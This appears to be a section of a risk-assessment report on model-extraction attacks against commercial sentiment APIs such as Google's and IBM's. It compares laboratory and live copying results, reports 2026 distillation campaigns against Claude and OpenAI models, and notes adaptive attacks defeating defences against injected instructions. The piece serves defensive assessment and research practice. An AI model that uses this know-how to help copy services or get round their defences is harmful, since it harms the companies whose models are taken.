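Unlimited queries are unrealistic for many models, but not for the best-known sentiment services. In their August 2025 review of research on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all. Some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries, though unlimited access was the second most common answer. Most of the image experiments in the review used 10,000 to 50,000 queries. A shop that runs its own sentiment model behind its review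 page could reasonably dismiss a laboratory attack of that size. Google and Amazon let anyone who pays query their services, and an attacker can collect half a million results in less than a day, so their query limits justify little or no reduction in the estimated risk.

### When a simulation understates the risk

Simulations usually test the original model on the kind of text it was built for, where a copy has little room to improve on it. On financial texts, the copies of Google's and IBM's services beat the originals by about 16 and 26 points. A company that looked only at simulations on familiar text would conclude that a copy is at best about as good as the original, and would miss the possibility that a competitor could use its service's answers to build a much better product for a specialised market.

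Most simulations also copy only one service, but a competitor can buy answers from several companies. On financial texts, the surrogate trained on answers from both Google and IBM was about five points more accurate than the better of the two surrogates trained on a single service. One company's precautions have a limited effect on this attack, because the competitor can still query the others.

An attacker may need to copy only part of the service. Oliynyk and colleagues describe research in which a surrogate scored higher, for the same number of queries, when it had to reproduce only some of an image classifier's classes. A competitor that only wants to find complaints could ignore the difference between neutral and positive reviews. If sentiment models behave the same way as the image classifier, experiments on the full task overstate the difficulty of this narrower attack.

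A laboratory test of a defence can also make a service look safer than it is if the company doesn't use that defence. The live studies found little sign of specific defences against copying.

Attackers may also need less knowledge of the target than expected. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, copied the decision rules of control systems without access to the systems' operating environments, and copied medical models that interpret images by using ordinary photographs instead of medical ones. Neither task is much like sentiment analysis, but both results are a reason not to assume that an attack will fail whenever the attacker lacks the right data.

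### Why a single correction factor would mislead

The table shows the ratio of the live result to the laboratory result for several earlier comparisons. If this ratio were the same for every result, we could multiply any laboratory result by it to get the live result. The accuracies and gains are averages over two simulated and two live services.

| Result | Simulated | Live | Live divided by simulated |
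|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy, financial texts | 86.2% | 84.4% | 0.98 |
| Surrogate's gain over its victim, financial texts | 8.7 points | 20.9 points | 2.4 |
| Altered Yelp reviews, ten tries, Google | 93.0% | 75.3% | 0.81 |
| Altered Yelp reviews, ten tries, Alibaba | 93.0% | 64.1% | 0.69 |
| Gibberish made on a copy, Google's translation system | 38% | 17.5% | 0.46 |

The first two factors come from the same surrogates and differ because the live services were less accurate than the simulated victims. The factor also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rate. The surrogates' error rate rose from 13.8% to 15.6%, so the factor would be 1.13 for error rate instead of 0.98 for accuracy.

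A factor taken from one study may not even apply to another laboratory study. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that measured how often altered images transferred from a copy to its victim. The maximum change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across these papers, and larger changes generally transfer more easily. They also sorted the 47 papers into 24 combinations of what the attacker knew about the victim's data, outputs and architecture, and they consider attacks comparable only within a combination. The most common combination had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations had none.

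An assessor can get a better estimate by starting with the experiment closest to the service in question and adjusting for one condition at a time. If there is a live result for the same harm, it should replace the laboratory figure. Otherwise, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected number. For the altered reviews in the example, a range of 11% to 48.6% gives an expected loss of $5,500 to $24,300.

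### Whether a competitor needs the service's answers

Open-weight language models may remove much of the reason to copy a sentiment service. Anyone can download such a model and either instruct it to label reviews or fine-tune it on public data. A competitor that can build an equally good product this way gains little from a company's answers, and the company can't blame copying for the whole loss. The part due to copying is

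A × (S − S₀) × C

where S₀ is the chance that the same competitor would have succeeded without querying the service.

The evidence for a high S₀ predates today's large language models, because BERT and RoBERTa are also open-weight models. Xu and colleagues' simulated victims, made from these two models and public film reviews, were more accurate than Google's and IBM's services on both kinds of text. By the standard used in the example, the public alternative also succeeded in all four cases. S₀ is then 5/6, the same as S, so the $16,700 loss attributed to copying falls to zero.

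This calculation can't settle the question for 2026, because it compares two services on two kinds of text in 2021, and both open models and commercial services have probably improved since. None of the live copying studies compares a sentiment service with a current open-weight language model. A company can make that comparison itself by having people label 400 of its customers' texts and running both models on them. If its service led by about four points or more, the difference would usually be larger than sampling error could explain. A lead is most likely in a language or industry for which the company has labelled data that nobody else can obtain.

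The objection is much weaker for the other two harms. An open-weight model may recognise sentiment very well but still distinguish "mixed" from "negative" differently from Amazon, and an attacker can learn how Amazon distinguishes them only from Amazon's answers. Open models also make manipulation easier. The attack that fooled Google's service on 75.3% of Yelp reviews used local classifiers, not a copy of the service. If better open models resemble commercial services more closely, they could reduce the reason to copy a service while increasing the risk of manipulation.

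### The copying campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies reported very large copying campaigns in 2026, but these targeted general language models rather than sentiment analysis services. The companies call the practice distillation, a standard term for training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

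OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes similar activity, an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

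If the accusations are right, the campaigns are good evidence that contracts alone don't stop a determined competitor. They violated Anthropic's terms of service, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic closed. An assessor shouldn't assume that nobody will try to copy a service just because its terms forbid it.

The campaigns are poor evidence that anyone wants to copy a sentiment service. According to Anthropic, the copiers wanted Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. Among the Alibaba targets listed by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the closest to sentiment analysis is customer-service dialogue. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that a copier can concentrate its queries on one valuable ability. Leading language models had abilities that the copiers could not easily get elsewhere, so S₀ was low,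 whereas good public alternatives already exist for sentiment analysis.

A single answer from a language model also gives a copy far more to learn from than a sentiment label does. A long reasoning transcript shows how to work through a problem. A choice among four sentiment labels contains at most two bits of information, so even 500,000 labels contain at most about 125 kilobytes. Confidence scores add information but still don't show how the service reached its answer.

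Companies have documented many attempts to copy language models, but researchers disagree about how much the copiers gain. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study which found that imitation mostly picks up a model's style and rarely its knowledge or ability. Anthropic, however, reports large gains in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the copying campaigns collected. By contrast, copies of sentiment services clearly work as classifiers, but there seem to be no public reports of anyone except researchers making them.

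The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. One account working at that rate could collect 25,000 sentiment labels in a month. Anthropic noticed repetitive prompts and coordination between accounts, but a customer who sends a sentiment service thousands of reviews from one account looks normal.

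The defences proposed for language models may not help sentiment services much. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. In the sentiment experiments, random changes to answers harmed customers more than they harmed surrogates, so a company that suspected the wrong account would harm a genuine customer for little protection. Diao and colleagues link the random choices that a generative model makes for different accounts, so that similar queries from extra accounts produce less new information. This defence cannot be applied to a sentiment classifier that always gives the same score to the same text, because it makes no random choices.

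### Why live tests are rare

Better estimates of S would have to come from tests on live services, where researchers face some of the same restrictions as competitors. A researcher can break a contract's ban on training competing models without selling anything. Releasing a very faithful copy could also harm the company, because Oliynyk and colleagues explain that the law protects machine-learning models as trade secrets and that a leaked model loses this protection.

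Live tests are also harder to interpret, because the company can change its model during the experiment. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend them anyway, with as stable a setup as possible. Researchers can't freeze a commercial model, but they can make a change during the experiment unlikely by collecting all the model's answers within a day.

The obstacles haven't prevented live research on language models. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of the security of language-model services. Of the 70 that attacked or measured something, 45 (64%) included a service in commercial use. The review covers many kinds of attack besides copying, and it doesn't cover sentiment services. Still, it suggests that the shortage of recent live tests on sentiment services may be due as much to a lack of interest as to contracts.

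Defences had much less live testing, with only 15 of 50 studies (30%) including a commercial service. Zhou and colleagues also describe research in which attackers who adapted their methods defeated all 12 defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of those defences had found success rates near zero for attackers. These defences protected language models from forbidden or hidden instructions, not from copying, but a company still shouldn't lower its estimate of S because of a defence that nobody has tested against an attacker who knows about it. Zhou and colleagues call for tests on both commercial services and open models, with the attacker's budget stated.

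### What a live test should report

Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to state what data the attacker had, which models they used, what the victim returned and how many queries the attack needed, including any used to tune the surrogate. They also recommend reporting accuracy, fidelity and the victim's own accuracy, and publishing failed attacks as well as successful ones. Papers often omit basic details. Only 18 of the 47 image papers stated whether the surrogate started from a pretrained model, and only 7 stated whether the victim did. On live sentiment services, pretraining raised fidelity by 12 to 48 points, so a result could be impossible to interpret if the paper doesn't report pretraining.

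A test on a live sentiment service should also report the following:

- The dates of all queries, the service's version if the company publishes one, and whether the researchers queried the company directly or through a reseller. A service's name doesn't always identify its model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days.
- The raw outputs, including every score and any error message, with the text that produced each one. Other researchers can then apply different cut-offs without paying for new answers.
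- The rule that turned scores into labels, and how the researchers counted neutral and mixed answers. They should fix this rule before looking at the results and show what happens under at least one other reasonable rule.
- Fidelity for each class, the share of texts in each class, and the fidelity of a control model that learned only from human labels.
- The results of sending the same texts at the beginning and end of the experiment. If none of 400 randomly chosen texts changes its label, the share of changed labels in the whole collection is probably below 0.75%. A later team can resend them to see whether the old result still applies.

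Published raw outputs can be used to train a surrogate. In Dai and colleagues' simulations, about 200 well-chosen answers were enough to reach a fidelity of 82.5%, so even a modest test set could help someone copy a service. Researchers could publish the texts, the code and the summary results, and give the service's answers only to those who want to check the work. Oliynyk and colleagues advise following established disclosure practice when a model proves especially easy to copy. That means telling the company privately and giving it time to respond before releasing the code.
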